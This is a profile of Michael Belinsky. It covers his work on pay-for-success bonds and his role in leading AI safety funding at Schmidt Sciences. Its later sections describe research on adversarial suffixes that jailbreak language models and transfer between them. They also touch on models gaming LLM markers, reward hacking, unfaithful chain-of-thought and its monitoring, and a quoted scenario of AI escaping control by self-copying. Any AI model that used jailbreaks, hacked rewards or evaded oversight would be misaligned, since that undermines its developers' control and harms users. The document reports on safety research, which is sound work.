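# Michael Belinsky: career and work on AI safety funding at Schmidt Sciences

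## Education and the founding of Instiglio

Michael (Mike) Belinsky is a director in the AI and Advanced Computing Institute (the AI Institute) of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024 to fund scientific research. In announcing it, the couple wrote that it had evolved from the science work of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture they started in 2017. The AI Institute makes grants for AI research, including research on AI safety, which a Schmidt Sciences job advertisement describes as work on understanding and controlling AI systems to manage the potential risks of advanced AI. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. Belinsky trained in economics and public policy, and the first organisation he helped to found arranged contracts under which governments and donors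 pay for social programmes only if the programmes work.

According to his résumé, Belinsky earned a bachelor's degree in economics and government from Dartmouth College in 2008 and a master's in public policy from Harvard Kennedy School in 2012. He also worked as an associate at Advanced Analytical Consulting Group in Boston, which did economic and statistical work for corporations and law firms. *Mike Belinsky*, a biography from Echoing Green, an organisation that gives fellowships to social entrepreneurs, also lists him as a 2012 fellow at Harvard's Hauser Center for Nonprofits, managing editor of the Harvard Kennedy Review, and a teaching assistant for an entrepreneurship course that Harvard's business and policy schools taught jointly. According to the résumé, he held the teaching job in 2010–2012 and advised on 40 student business plans, three of which won Echoing Green fellowships.

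By the end of his degree, Belinsky was studying social impact bonds, also known as pay-for-success contracts, in which private investors fund a social programme and the government repays them only if the programme achieves agreed results. He helped the Massachusetts finance office design a plan to keep young offenders from returning to prison, through a Kennedy School unit that gave governments free technical assistance. In March 2012, he announced on his blog that he and a fellow student, Angela Wyse, had published their thesis on the plan (Belinsky, 2012). The title of the thesis described it as the first such contract in the United States, but New York City's bond began earlier, in September 2012. Massachusetts launched its project in February 2014. *Massachusetts Launches Landmark Initiative to Reduce Recidivism Among At-Risk Youth* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2014) called the $27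 million deal the country's largest financial investment in a pay-for-success contract.

Two of Belinsky's classmates had the idea of taking these contracts to poorer countries. According to a Kennedy School profile (Lucht 2017), Avnish Gungadurdoss was complaining over lunch about the lack of accountability in international development when Michael Eddy brought up social impact bonds. Belinsky joined them to write a business plan, which they entered for a Harvard innovation prize sponsored by the consulting firm Accenture. They won in March 2012, receiving $10,000 and a summer at Harvard's Innovation Lab, where the team worked out its business model. Harvard Gazette's *HKS students win public service innovation award* lists five winners, including David Bullon and Madalina Pruna, but later accounts list three founders. The three were turning down job offers at the time, and Belinsky told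 an interviewer for Americas Quarterly's *Business Innovator* that they were young and this was the time to take risks.

Instiglio chose Colombia for its first pilot and did not get a bond out of it. Accounts differ on what the pilot was. Americas Quarterly described a plan with the mayor of Medellín to reduce adolescent pregnancy, with investors repaid if the rate fell by an agreed percentage; Lucht describes a first project on school dropout, which the team pitched to Sergio Fajardo, the governor of the surrounding region of Antioquia. In September 2013 CivSource's *The Gallery*, a column based on an interview with Belinsky, reported that the contracts for the pregnancy project were still in preparation and that the team was raising money for it. Leadership for Networked World's *Instiglio Ties Development Financing to Results* says only that the Colombian effort ended without an impact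 bond and taught the team which programmes and political environments suit one. (Leadership for a Networked World ran the prize with Accenture, and staff of both signed the CivSource column, so neither is a detached witness.)

Echoing Green gave Gungadurdoss a fellowship for Instiglio in 2013. Belinsky, who had sat on the council that judged Echoing Green's applicants in 2012, also received one. Forbes put both men on its "30 Under 30" list of social entrepreneurs. Belinsky's staff biography at Schmidt Sciences, *Mike Belinsky*, presents the fellowship and the Forbes award as honours for Instiglio's best-known project, a bond for schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan. If Belinsky's fellowship also dates from 2013, it was for a plan, since teaching under the bond did not begin until 2015.

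### The Educate Girls bond

Despite its name, an impact bond is a set of contracts rather than a bond. Brookings' *What Can We Learn from the Results of the World's First Development* (2018), the transcript of a public event, describes the usual sequence. An investor advances money to a service provider, which runs the programme. An independent evaluator checks whether the programme has achieved the results that all parties agreed on beforehand. If it has, an outcome payer repays the investor with a profit. Otherwise, the investor bears the loss. The outcome payer is a government in a social impact bond and a donor in a development impact bond, so the latter can be used where the government cannot or will not pay. An intermediary usually brings the parties together and structures the deal, which was Instiglio's business.

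In Rajasthan the service provider was Educate Girls, an Indian nonprofit whose volunteers went door to door looking for girls who were not in school and taught extra reading and maths in government classrooms. The founders' 2012 plan had counted on money from Britain's Department for International Development, but in the final deal the outcome payer was the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) and the investor was the UBS Optimus Foundation, which advanced $270,000. Educate Girls' *Two Years Into The World's First Development Impact Bond For Education* (2017) dates the launch to June 2014, while *Educate Girls*, a case study by Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, dates it to May 2015. The three years of teaching began in September 2015.

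The evaluator was IDinsight, a nonprofit research firm, and Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues (2018), in *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond*, set out its method and results. Learning counted for 80 per cent of the payment. IDinsight matched 282 villages in pairs and chose one of each pair at random, so that 141 villages, with 166 schools, received the programme and another 141 villages, also with 166 schools, did not. Surveyors tested the pupils at the start and at the end of each school year on basic Hindi, English and maths, with a top score of 16 levels. The payment then rested on one number:

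*total gain in programme villages − total gain in comparison villages*

A pupil's gain was the last score minus the first. Using a total rather than an average mattered because an average would have penalized Educate Girls for bringing in the weakest pupils. A girl new to school started at the lowest possible score, 3, and every level she gained raised the total, even if she stayed far behind her classmates.

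The remaining 20 per cent depended on how many out-of-school girls aged 7 to 14 Educate Girls enrolled. The partners decided that a census of the comparison villages would cost too much, so nobody can tell how many of these girls would have gone to school anyway.

| Outcome | Share of payment | Comparison group | Target | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning gains, grades 3 to 5 | 80% | Yes, random | 5,592 levels | 8,940 levels |
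| Enrolment of out-of-school girls | 20% | None | 79% | 92% (768 of 837) |

The learning result is the stronger evidence. The programme villages pulled ahead by 1,461 levels in the first year and another 1,434 in the second, so with one year left Educate Girls was at about half its target. In the third year they gained another 6,045. Educate Girls had used the yearly test data to change its teaching, adding home visits and remedial classes for children who were often absent. Over the three years, pupils in programme schools gained 28 per cent more than pupils elsewhere, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, which is large for a school programme. In the first year the partners had lowered the learning target from 6,664 levels, but the final total exceeded even the original target by 34 per cent.

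CIFF therefore repaid the $270,000 with a return of 15 per cent a year. The return totalled $144,085, and the UBS Optimus Foundation kept none of it as profit. At the Brookings event, IDinsight's chief executive, Neil Buddy Shah, said that a third of it would go to Educate Girls and the rest to other development programmes.

The best-supported figure for the number of children the bond reached is about 7,300. Kitzmüller and colleagues count 7,318 pupils in the programme schools, and Brookings gives 7,300 children in 166 schools. Leadership for a Networked World gives 18,000, and the Government Outcomes Lab lists "18k+" service users, but the final evaluation does not support a figure that large. Neither of the higher figures comes with a breakdown. The Leadership for a Networked World profile dates from before the investor had received any payment, so its number may have been a projection,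 or it may include children outside the tested grades.

Belinsky's part was designing the bond. According to his staff biography, he led the design team, and the Digital Harbor Foundation's *Mike Belinsky* has nearly the same sentence, which suggests that both rest on his own account. The CivSource interview adds some independent detail. In 2013 he described how Instiglio would rebuild the Indian charity's monitoring system so that staff could spot poor results early and change course, as they did in the third year. Others were more clearly responsible for the results. Belinsky left for the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, on a date the biographies do not give. By March 2017 Lucht was describing Gungadurdoss as the leader of the Rajasthan project, and Gungadurdoss spoke for Instiglio when the partners presented the results in July 2018.

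### Belinsky's views on paying for results

In January 2012, before Instiglio had a project, Belinsky published *Social Impact Bonds* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He called the bond "a learning tool for a society that is still discovering best practices." He argued that a government that already knew the best use of its money would not need to ask a provider to find one, and that making providers wait for payment would be a pointless burden if they always delivered the same known results. He put the most stress on an indirect benefit, that a government that has to pay by results must start measuring them and may then do the same for the rest of its spending.

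Belinsky said that bonds are sometimes the wrong tool. In a blog post about a proposal to use them to help elderly couples in England move out of large houses, he wrote that if a government could do the job as well and at the same scale, it should perhaps do it alone and keep the savings. He also saw a conflict of interest in a Minnesota proposal under which the state might both pay for the results and judge whether the provider had achieved them.

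Belinsky told Leadership for a Networked World that Instiglio looked for programmes with quantifiable impact and, when a government was the payer, for a highly placed champion and a procurement system that could handle contracts lasting several years. A champion was needed because of what he called the "innovation penalty". He told CivSource that social impact bonds are harder to explain because they are new, and that a deal, which takes a year on average to put together, will survive only if it is the payer's top political priority. The one bond that Instiglio carried through in these years avoided this problem because a foundation was paying and the government of Rajasthan only had to open its schools. Governments in poorer countries still rarely acted as payers. By July 2018, Brookings had counted 113 impact bonds worldwide, and the only social impact bond outside high-income countries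 was an employment project in Colombia.

On risk, Belinsky began with enthusiasm and became more careful. In 2012 he told Americas Quarterly that the attraction for a government was being able to pass on risk that it had always had to carry. A year later he was telling CivSource that the first bonds had been too "categorical" in loading all of it onto investors, who would stay away or put in less if the risk was too great. Azemati, Belinsky and colleagues, in *Social Impact Bonds*, a 2013 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, expected that governments might have to share more of it. Their example was the first American bond, New York City's scheme for teenagers in the Rikers Island jail, where Goldman Sachs lent $9.6 million but Bloomberg Philanthropies guaranteed the first $7.2 million. (In 2015 the evaluation found no fall in reoffending, the city paid nothing, and the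 guarantee absorbed most of the loss.)

In the same article, the six authors wrote that lawyers, evaluators and intermediaries cost roughly the same whatever the size of the programme, and they thought those costs were worth bearing in most cases only for a contract of at least $20 million. They were writing about American governments, but the Educate Girls bond was a small fraction of that size, and Kitzmüller and colleagues concede that it was expensive relative to the programme it paid for. As a way of delivering schooling cheaply, the bond would fail the test in the article Belinsky co-wrote, though it is easier to defend as a trial of the method.

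The results in Rajasthan support Belinsky's view on contract length. He told CivSource that one or two years might be too short, and that contracts of seven or eight years did not yet exist. More than two thirds of the learning gain in Rajasthan came in the third year. A two-year contract would have had a lower target, but it would also have ended before the changes in teaching had produced most of their effect.

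Belinsky acknowledged two criticisms in the 2013 interview. One was that nobody knew whether the bonds worked in the long run, so governments should slow down until there was proof. The other was that investors' profits might "infect the operations of service providers with a desire to make money." He replied that many nonprofits were short of money and that bonds offered them opportunity and instruments, but this did not answer either criticism.

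The 2018 results partly meet the demand for proof. They show that Educate Girls' teaching worked in one district over three years, but not that the bond made it work, because the comparison villages had no programme at all. Testing the bond would have required a third group of villages where Educate Girls did the same work on an ordinary grant. Brookings noted at the time that the field still lacked rigorous evidence comparing such bonds with other ways of paying, in a passage quoted by Slobig (2018) in *Safeena Husain on Breaking the Cycle of Illiteracy*. Azemati and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a success might not reveal which part of the package was responsible. Safeena Husain, who founded Educate Girls, does credit the contract, saying that the constant flow of data led her staff to redesign the curriculum from scratch. She is well placed to know, but a grant with the same yearly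 tests might have had the same effect.

The Rajasthan bond provides little evidence about how the profit motive affects such projects. Its investor was a charitable foundation that gave its return away, so no profit-seeking investor was in a position to press a charity for money.

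## From nonprofit consulting to an AI safety research agenda, to 2024

After Instiglio, Belinsky advised foundations, nonprofits and impact investors at the Bridgespan Group. His title there is case team leader in an undated Echoing Green biography and principal in his Schmidt Sciences biography. Principal is usually the more senior title in consulting, so he was probably promoted from one to the other. He led teams that worked on clients' strategy and how to carry it out, and he helped build the firm's practice in impact investing, which Bridgespan (2018) defined as investment intended to have a social and environmental impact as well as a financial return.

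Impact bonds are a small branch of that field, so the work followed on from what Belinsky did at Instiglio. He had also written a Harvard Business School case, "For-Profit Philanthropy", as a student, according to his résumé. Bridgespan wrote in 2018 that impact investing was becoming more important to its work. It said that many of its philanthropic clients were now limited liability companies, which can invest in businesses more freely than foundations can, and that institutional investors wanted more rigour. The biographies name no clients or projects, so it is hard to judge how much Belinsky contributed to the practice.

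He then joined Schmidt Futures, which finds talented people across fields, generations and regions and connects them for public benefit, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Belinsky worked on its Talent Ventures portfolio. According to his Digital Harbor Foundation biography from this period, he helped develop the portfolio, supported existing programmes on strategy and execution, and helped design and launch new ones.

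Belinsky's title at Schmidt Futures was probably Director of Talent Ventures. The Org, a website of organisation charts, lists him under that title, while the Digital Harbor Foundation gives no title. The staff list on Schmidt Futures' *Our people* page includes an unnamed "Director, Talent Ventures", but the list is alphabetical and the entry comes between Alexander and Bose, where Belinsky would be. The web address of the entry's photograph contains "2022/03", so if the photograph is his, he was at Schmidt Futures by about March 2022. The newest picture on the page dates from July 2023, so he was probably still there that summer.

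The Schmidts founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024, and Belinsky had joined its AI Institute by 11 February 2025, when a press release, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), quoted him as a director in the institute and lead of its AI Safety Science programme. A Singapore government conference page, SCAI's *Michael Belinsky* (2025), gives his title that April as "Director, AI Institute". The Org lists him as "Director & Institute Lead", but Schmidt Sciences calls him only a director in the institute. According to the staff biography, he supports the institute's strategy and management and the design of its AI programmes. This is close to what he did for Talent Ventures. An undated Schmidt Sciences page also lists him as an adviser to AI2050, its awards programme for AI researchers.

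Neither Belinsky nor Schmidt Sciences appears to have explained publicly how he came to work on AI safety. His biographies mention no technical training in AI and no earlier job in it. The computing skills on his 2012 résumé are Excel, SQL, the statistics packages Stata, SAS and R, and some web design. His staff biography does not mention Schmidt Futures, so it does not show whether he applied for the AI post or moved across when the Schmidts set up the new organisation.

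### The SAFE-AI draft agenda

The programme first set out what it wanted to fund in Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* ("Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI"), a five-page draft research agenda dated September 2024. The document names no author, and no dated source shows that Belinsky was at the institute that month, so it is evidence of the programme's position but not necessarily his. Its concern with whether tests measure the right thing also arose in his earlier work on the Rajasthan bond, but is common to any programme about evaluation.

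Schmidt Sciences limited the agenda to the most advanced LLMs, including those that handle speech, code, images and video, and to agents (AI systems that can act in the real world, alone or in groups). It conceded that "AI safety" is not well defined and that researchers have not agreed on which properties a safe system must have.

Schmidt Sciences' main criticism was of benchmarks, the standard sets of tests researchers use to compare AI models. It said that several safety benchmarks now existed, but that their scientific basis was "rarely clear" and new models were quickly surpassing them. Once most models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show which of them is safer, and a high score offers little reassurance if nobody knows what it predicts. Schmidt Sciences concluded that there was still no clear way to know whether an LLM was safe and trustworthy.

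Schmidt Sciences therefore wanted a general method for building benchmarks, one that would apply to all models and keep working as the technology changed rapidly. It hoped researchers would learn how data, training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) affect what a model does, and then design tests from those principles, though it wrote only that this "may" be possible. The research questions fall under three headings: assurance, generalisability, and frameworks for testing.

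Assurance here means justified confidence that a system will behave in a certain way. Schmidt Sciences asked whether statistics, theoretical computer science or metrology (the science of measurement) could quantify it. Simple statistics can already do this in easy cases. For example, a company might want to claim that its customer-service agent reveals private data in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. About 30,000 independent test conversations without a leak would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. But this holds only if real conversations resemble the test ones, which they won't when a user is deliberately trying to extract the data.

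Stronger guarantees existed only for simple properties and, according to the agenda, were not yet possible for complex safety properties. Schmidt Sciences did want to support one kind, certified robustness, which is a proof that a model's answer will stay the same as long as any change to the input is below a stated size. For example, such a proof can show that slightly altering the pixels of a photograph will not change how a model labels it.

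Schmidt Sciences also asked how developers should set thresholds, the test results at which they treat a capability as concerning. It wrote that developers set them only by intuition, and cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company must add safeguards as its models become more capable.

### Test questions in the training data

An LLM's training text may include the tests that researchers later give it. The model can then do well from memory, a problem known as contamination.

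Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 60 per cent of such questions without having been trained on them. If 30 of the test's questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers, it will get those 30 right, plus about 42 of the other 70, and score about 72. A better model that can solve 68 per cent, and was trained on none of the questions, will score about 68 and look worse.

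Testers can search the training data for copies of the questions, if the developer lets them see it. But a search for exact copies misses reworded or translated questions, and Schmidt Sciences asked specifically about prompts that are related in meaning but not identical. Testers can also write new questions. In the example, the first model would fall to about 60 while the second stayed at 68, which would expose the leak. But the new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, and once they are public they can leak too.

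It is also unclear what should count as cheating. A student who works through past exam papers gains real knowledge, and a model trained on similar questions may too. The agenda called for tests of general ability instead of prior exposure, which leaves open how to tell the two apart. Two of the first 27 projects that the programme funded have titles about contamination, including "What Counts as Contamination?", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. A model could learn to refuse the harmful requests in a published safety benchmark but still comply when a user words them differently.

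### From small models to large ones

Schmidt Sciences thought a test result would have only modest value if it applied to a single model. This matters especially for university researchers, who often lack the resources to work on the largest systems and can more easily study small models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and examine. The agenda includes the question of how far conclusions from these models apply to larger ones, and how far conclusions from current models apply to future ones.

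One possible tool is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to smaller models and extend to bigger ones. A common form is:

*error = a × size^(−b)*

Here *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If *b* is 0.1, a model ten times as large has about 79 per cent of the smaller model's error, and a model a hundred times as large has about 63 per cent. Schmidt Sciences asked whether researchers could make such laws rigorous enough for confident predictions about safety, and whether one simple formula could cover several families of models. It thought research on these questions had barely begun.

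A smooth fall in average error can hide an abrupt change in what a model can do. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, all of which must go right. A small model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. A larger model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete it in 11 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete it in 60 per cent. Researchers who tested only the small model might well conclude that the danger was negligible. They would have seen the danger earlier if they had scored each step separately, provided they knew which steps to test.

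Companies also use different methods to fine-tune their models to refuse harmful requests, so a finding about refusals in a small open-weight model may not hold for a large commercial one even if the scaling law is right.

Groups of agents pose a similar problem, because they may behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not reveal. Schmidt Sciences asked what a proof that one agent is safe implies about many agents working together.

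Schmidt Sciences also had doubts about rating models by comparing them in pairs. Some researchers use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 200-point lead can expect to take about 76 per cent of the points. Schmidt Sciences objected that each comparison gives only one bit of information about two very complex objects. Such a rating also cannot show whether the top-rated model is safe enough to use.

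### Automated testing

Schmidt Sciences believed that only automated testing could be adequate for systems so large, varied and fast-changing. For agents, this requires a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can do almost anything without causing harm. The sandbox must also resemble the place where the agent will work, or the results will mean little. These aims conflict most when the agent is meant to use the open internet, because a realistic copy is hard to build and the internet itself is not closed. Another question in the agenda is how to measure what the agent software adds to the underlying LLM's abilities.

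Automated testing often means having one LLM mark another's answers, as Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Safety Institute, allows. The marker may be biased, and a model trained to get better marks may learn to exploit the marker's mistakes without giving better answers. Schmidt Sciences wanted research on keeping markers accurate and neutral when models are trained this way, and asked whether a fully automated system could take over people's roles in testing.

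A smaller, applied part of the agenda was to produce actual benchmarks for weaknesses that discourage schools, hospitals and other important users from relying more on LLMs. These weaknesses included inaccuracy, defamation, deception, misreading what a user wants, and breaches of privacy. Problems found in this work would inform the basic research.

### What the programme would not fund

Schmidt Sciences listed five kinds of research it did not plan to support for the time being and said it would revisit the list.

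| Excluded research | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave | It belongs to "good and important engineering advances", not basic science |
| Socio-technical research, including ethics, policy and governance | These issues are "hugely important", but Schmidt Sciences and others would fund them separately |
| Conventional formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification | Schmidt Sciences doubted that it could yet prove important safety properties of the largest LLMs, and a British agency, ARIA, planned to fund it |
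| New methods for improving safety, such as better fine-tuning or making a model forget harmful knowledge | Some would emerge from the funded research anyway, and they would matter more in later stages |
| Catastrophic risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cyber-security capabilities, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources | None |

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists several verification projects, including one on verifying AI safety at the hardware level. Schmidt Sciences soon relaxed its exclusion of safety methods. By April 2025, the programme's stated goal in *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) included methods for "improving" the safety of LLMs as well as testing it.

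The exclusion of catastrophic risk is the hardest to assess, because the document contains no argument for it. A sound general method for building benchmarks would also help people who test models for knowledge of biological weapons, so the programme could contribute to that work without funding it directly. But the exclusion fits badly with the agenda's own question about thresholds. Anthropic's policy, the example it cites, sets thresholds mainly for catastrophic risks, and researchers who cannot study those risks will find it hard to check whether a better way of setting thresholds works where it matters most. The exclusion may also have been less strict in practice, since one of the first 27 projects is titled "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity".

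## The first AI safety grants and Belinsky's public statements, 2025

On 11 February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced the first grants of its AI Safety Science programme and named Belinsky as the programme's lead. The grants totalled $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, at the Mila institute in Quebec; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Schmidt Sciences planned to bring the recipients together in California later that year.

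The grants also came with computing resources that university researchers often lack. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, provided time on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. The cluster is large enough for studying existing open-weight models but far too small for training one like those the leading companies sell. By September 2025 the Center for AI Safety was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

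Belinsky wanted the programme to work on "the current systems that people use today", according to COINTURK FINANCE's *Eric Schmidt Funds $10 Million A.I. Safety Research Initiative*, which contrasts these with outdated models such as OpenAI's GPT-2. The article gives no source for the quotation, so it is weaker evidence than the press release. The aim fits the SAFE-AI draft, but research on Kolter's subject shows that it is hard for academics to meet.

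### Why attacks on one model work on another

Kolter's project was on adversarial transfer, in which an attack developed for one AI model also works on others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, his research in 2023 had shown how to bypass the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. Transfer can leave a model vulnerable even when a company keeps its workings secret, because an attacker can develop the attack on a model that anyone can download. If researchers knew what causes transfer, they might be able to block a whole family of attacks instead of one at a time.

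Kolter co-wrote a study of this question with Ball, Hasrati and others, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). Its acknowledgements list a German government programme but not Schmidt Sciences, so the grant may not have paid for the work. The team used four open-weight models and 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. For each request, a program searched for 100 suffixes, strings of nonsense text that might make the model comply when added to the end, giving 10,000 suffixes per model. The team then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model, and used another LLM to judge whether the model had complied. In a check, the judge agreed with people 98.65 per cent of the time.

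To explain the results, the team looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request. Earlier researchers had found that these differ in a consistent way between harmful and harmless requests:

*refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests*

Adding this quantity to a model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from refusal. In every model, suffixes that pushed further were more likely to work on new requests. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model.

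Similarity in meaning between a request and the one a suffix was made for explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the suffix's success in each model. The team also used its findings to adjust the search for suffixes, which raised the success rate on one model from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. This suggests that the push is a cause of success and not just correlated with it.

The study is less informative about transfer between models, which was the subject of Kolter's grant. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made for Llama, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. A stronger push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks worked in the other direction to reveal any pattern. All four models were also small and dated from 2023 or 2024, so the explanation may not hold for the systems most people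 use.

### Reliability and cyberattacks

Twelve of the first 27 project titles mention agents. One of them, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", refers to an engineering standard under which a system works 99.999 per cent of the time. The project is probably Narayanan's, because he is part of a Princeton team that studied the same problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and thanked Schmidt Sciences in that paper.

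Benchmarks for agents usually report an average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but can never rely on the second. Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference by running each task several times and calculating:

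*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0, although their success rates are the same.

This is one of twelve measures. Others cover whether an agent still succeeds when a tool fails or a user rewords a request, whether its stated confidence matches its record, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. The team left harm out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still get a high average score.

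The team tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. The size of that gap depends partly on the team's decision to weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and the tests did not include deliberate attacks. Still, the work addresses one of the complaints in the SAFE-AI draft, because these measures can show how an agent is likely to fail, which a single benchmark score cannot.

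*CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports two other grants, both to the University of Illinois. Daniel Kang would test whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Bo Li would build a virtual environment that attacks AI systems automatically, and study how much access to a model different kinds of evaluation need. The question of access matters to outside testers, who can often see only a model's answers and not its inner workings.

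Li's project, like Kang's, is close to research that the SAFE-AI draft had excluded, in Li's case red-teaming. COINTURK FINANCE also quotes Kang as saying that autonomous cyberattacks could be a first step towards an AI system escaping a laboratory's control and copying itself.

### The call on inference-time compute

The programme's next call for proposals, on inference-time compute, opened on 13 March 2025. Inference-time compute is the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 use it to work through a problem in steps, check the steps and try several approaches before they answer. Schmidt Sciences asked applicants to name the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity that inference-time compute had created, and to explain how they would address it.

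Applicants had until 30 April to reply in up to 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences planned to invite some of them to submit full proposals in May. It offered up to $500,000 for projects lasting 12 to 18 months and wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of 2025. This was a fast schedule for academic research, but with a slower one, teams might have studied models that companies had already replaced.

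One of the suggested topics was whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful to how it reaches an answer. If it is, people can read the reasoning and notice when a model plans something harmful. A simple test is to give the model a question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out the real cause. Schmidt Sciences also asked whether more faithful reasoning would make models safer in practice. It might not, because somebody still has to read the reasoning and act on it.

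The programme's goals now included "improving" the safety of LLMs, so applicants could also propose changes to how models are designed. The call now excluded research on catastrophic risk only if it was unrelated to inference-time compute.

Schmidt Sciences later listed 20 projects on the subject. If each had received the maximum, they would have cost $10 million, as much as the first round. Three titles mention faithfulness, and another is "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?" At least one project aimed to improve models directly, by preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training without doing what its developers wanted. The call does not mention Belinsky, though as the programme's lead he probably had a say in it.

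### Singapore and the Alignment Project

On 26 April 2025 Belinsky took part in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from China and the West, and officials from several governments. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists Belinsky among its individual contributors.

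Song and colleagues recommend technical research in three areas. Risk assessment covers methods for measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Song and colleagues argue that rival companies and countries have reason to share some of this work, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

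It is not possible to tell which parts of the list Belinsky influenced, if any. An eight-member planning committee wrote its first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, and revised it after participants commented. The contributors took part as individuals, so the list does not commit Schmidt Sciences to its contents. Some of the priorities, such as better benchmarks and a science of measurement for AI risk, also appear in the SAFE-AI draft, but they were common in the field. The SAFE-AI draft had excluded others, including research on dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

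The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), followed a second meeting in May. It mentions neither Belinsky nor Schmidt Sciences, but Kolter and many other contributors to the first edition are missing too, so Belinsky's absence does not suggest that he disagreed with it. The new edition makes societal resilience (society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse) a fourth area of research.

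On 30 July 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it was joining the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, led the fund, and other members included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Together the members planned to provide up to $20 million, with up to $1.3 million per project. Schmidt Sciences did not say how much it would contribute. Kolter and Bengio, both recipients of Schmidt Sciences' first AI safety grants, joined the project's advisory board.

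Mark Greaves, the executive director of AI and advanced computing at Schmidt Sciences, spoke for the organization on this occasion. His title suggests that he, not Belinsky, ran the AI Institute. Belinsky appears to have said little in public about AI that year beyond his two press quotations.

### Was AI safety science underfunded?

In the February announcement, Belinsky called the science of AI safety a crucial new field that was "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government." Schmidt Sciences gave no figures to support this, and the claim is hard to check directly because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research.

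All three groups were already paying for some of this research, so the question is whether they were paying enough. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had earlier awarded $10.9 million for work on safe AI, slightly more than Schmidt Sciences' first round. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had contributed to a fund for safety research, along with Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

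The Alignment Project's first round provides some evidence of a funding shortage. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than 8 per cent of the total. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, so the 41 shortlisted applications that were not funded are better evidence of a shortage. However, expert reviewers may have rejected some of those because of their quality rather than a lack of money.

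Spending on safety research also looks tiny compared with spending on AI as a whole. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the year's AI investment was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which means hundreds of billions of dollars. The Alignment Project's $20 million is less than 0.01 per cent of that. But much of the investment goes on chips and data centres, so the comparison doesn't show much about how much money safety researchers could use well.

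The economic argument for Belinsky's claim is stronger than the figures. Schmidt Sciences later wrote that companies have weak commercial reasons to pay for basic safety research, because its benefits are widely shared and may take a long time to arrive. A company that funded a better way of testing models would bear the whole cost, and its competitors could use the method for free. Companies might therefore spend too little even if they take safety seriously. The argument is less convincing for governments, which exist partly to pay for things that markets neglect, although each government may hope that another will pay first.

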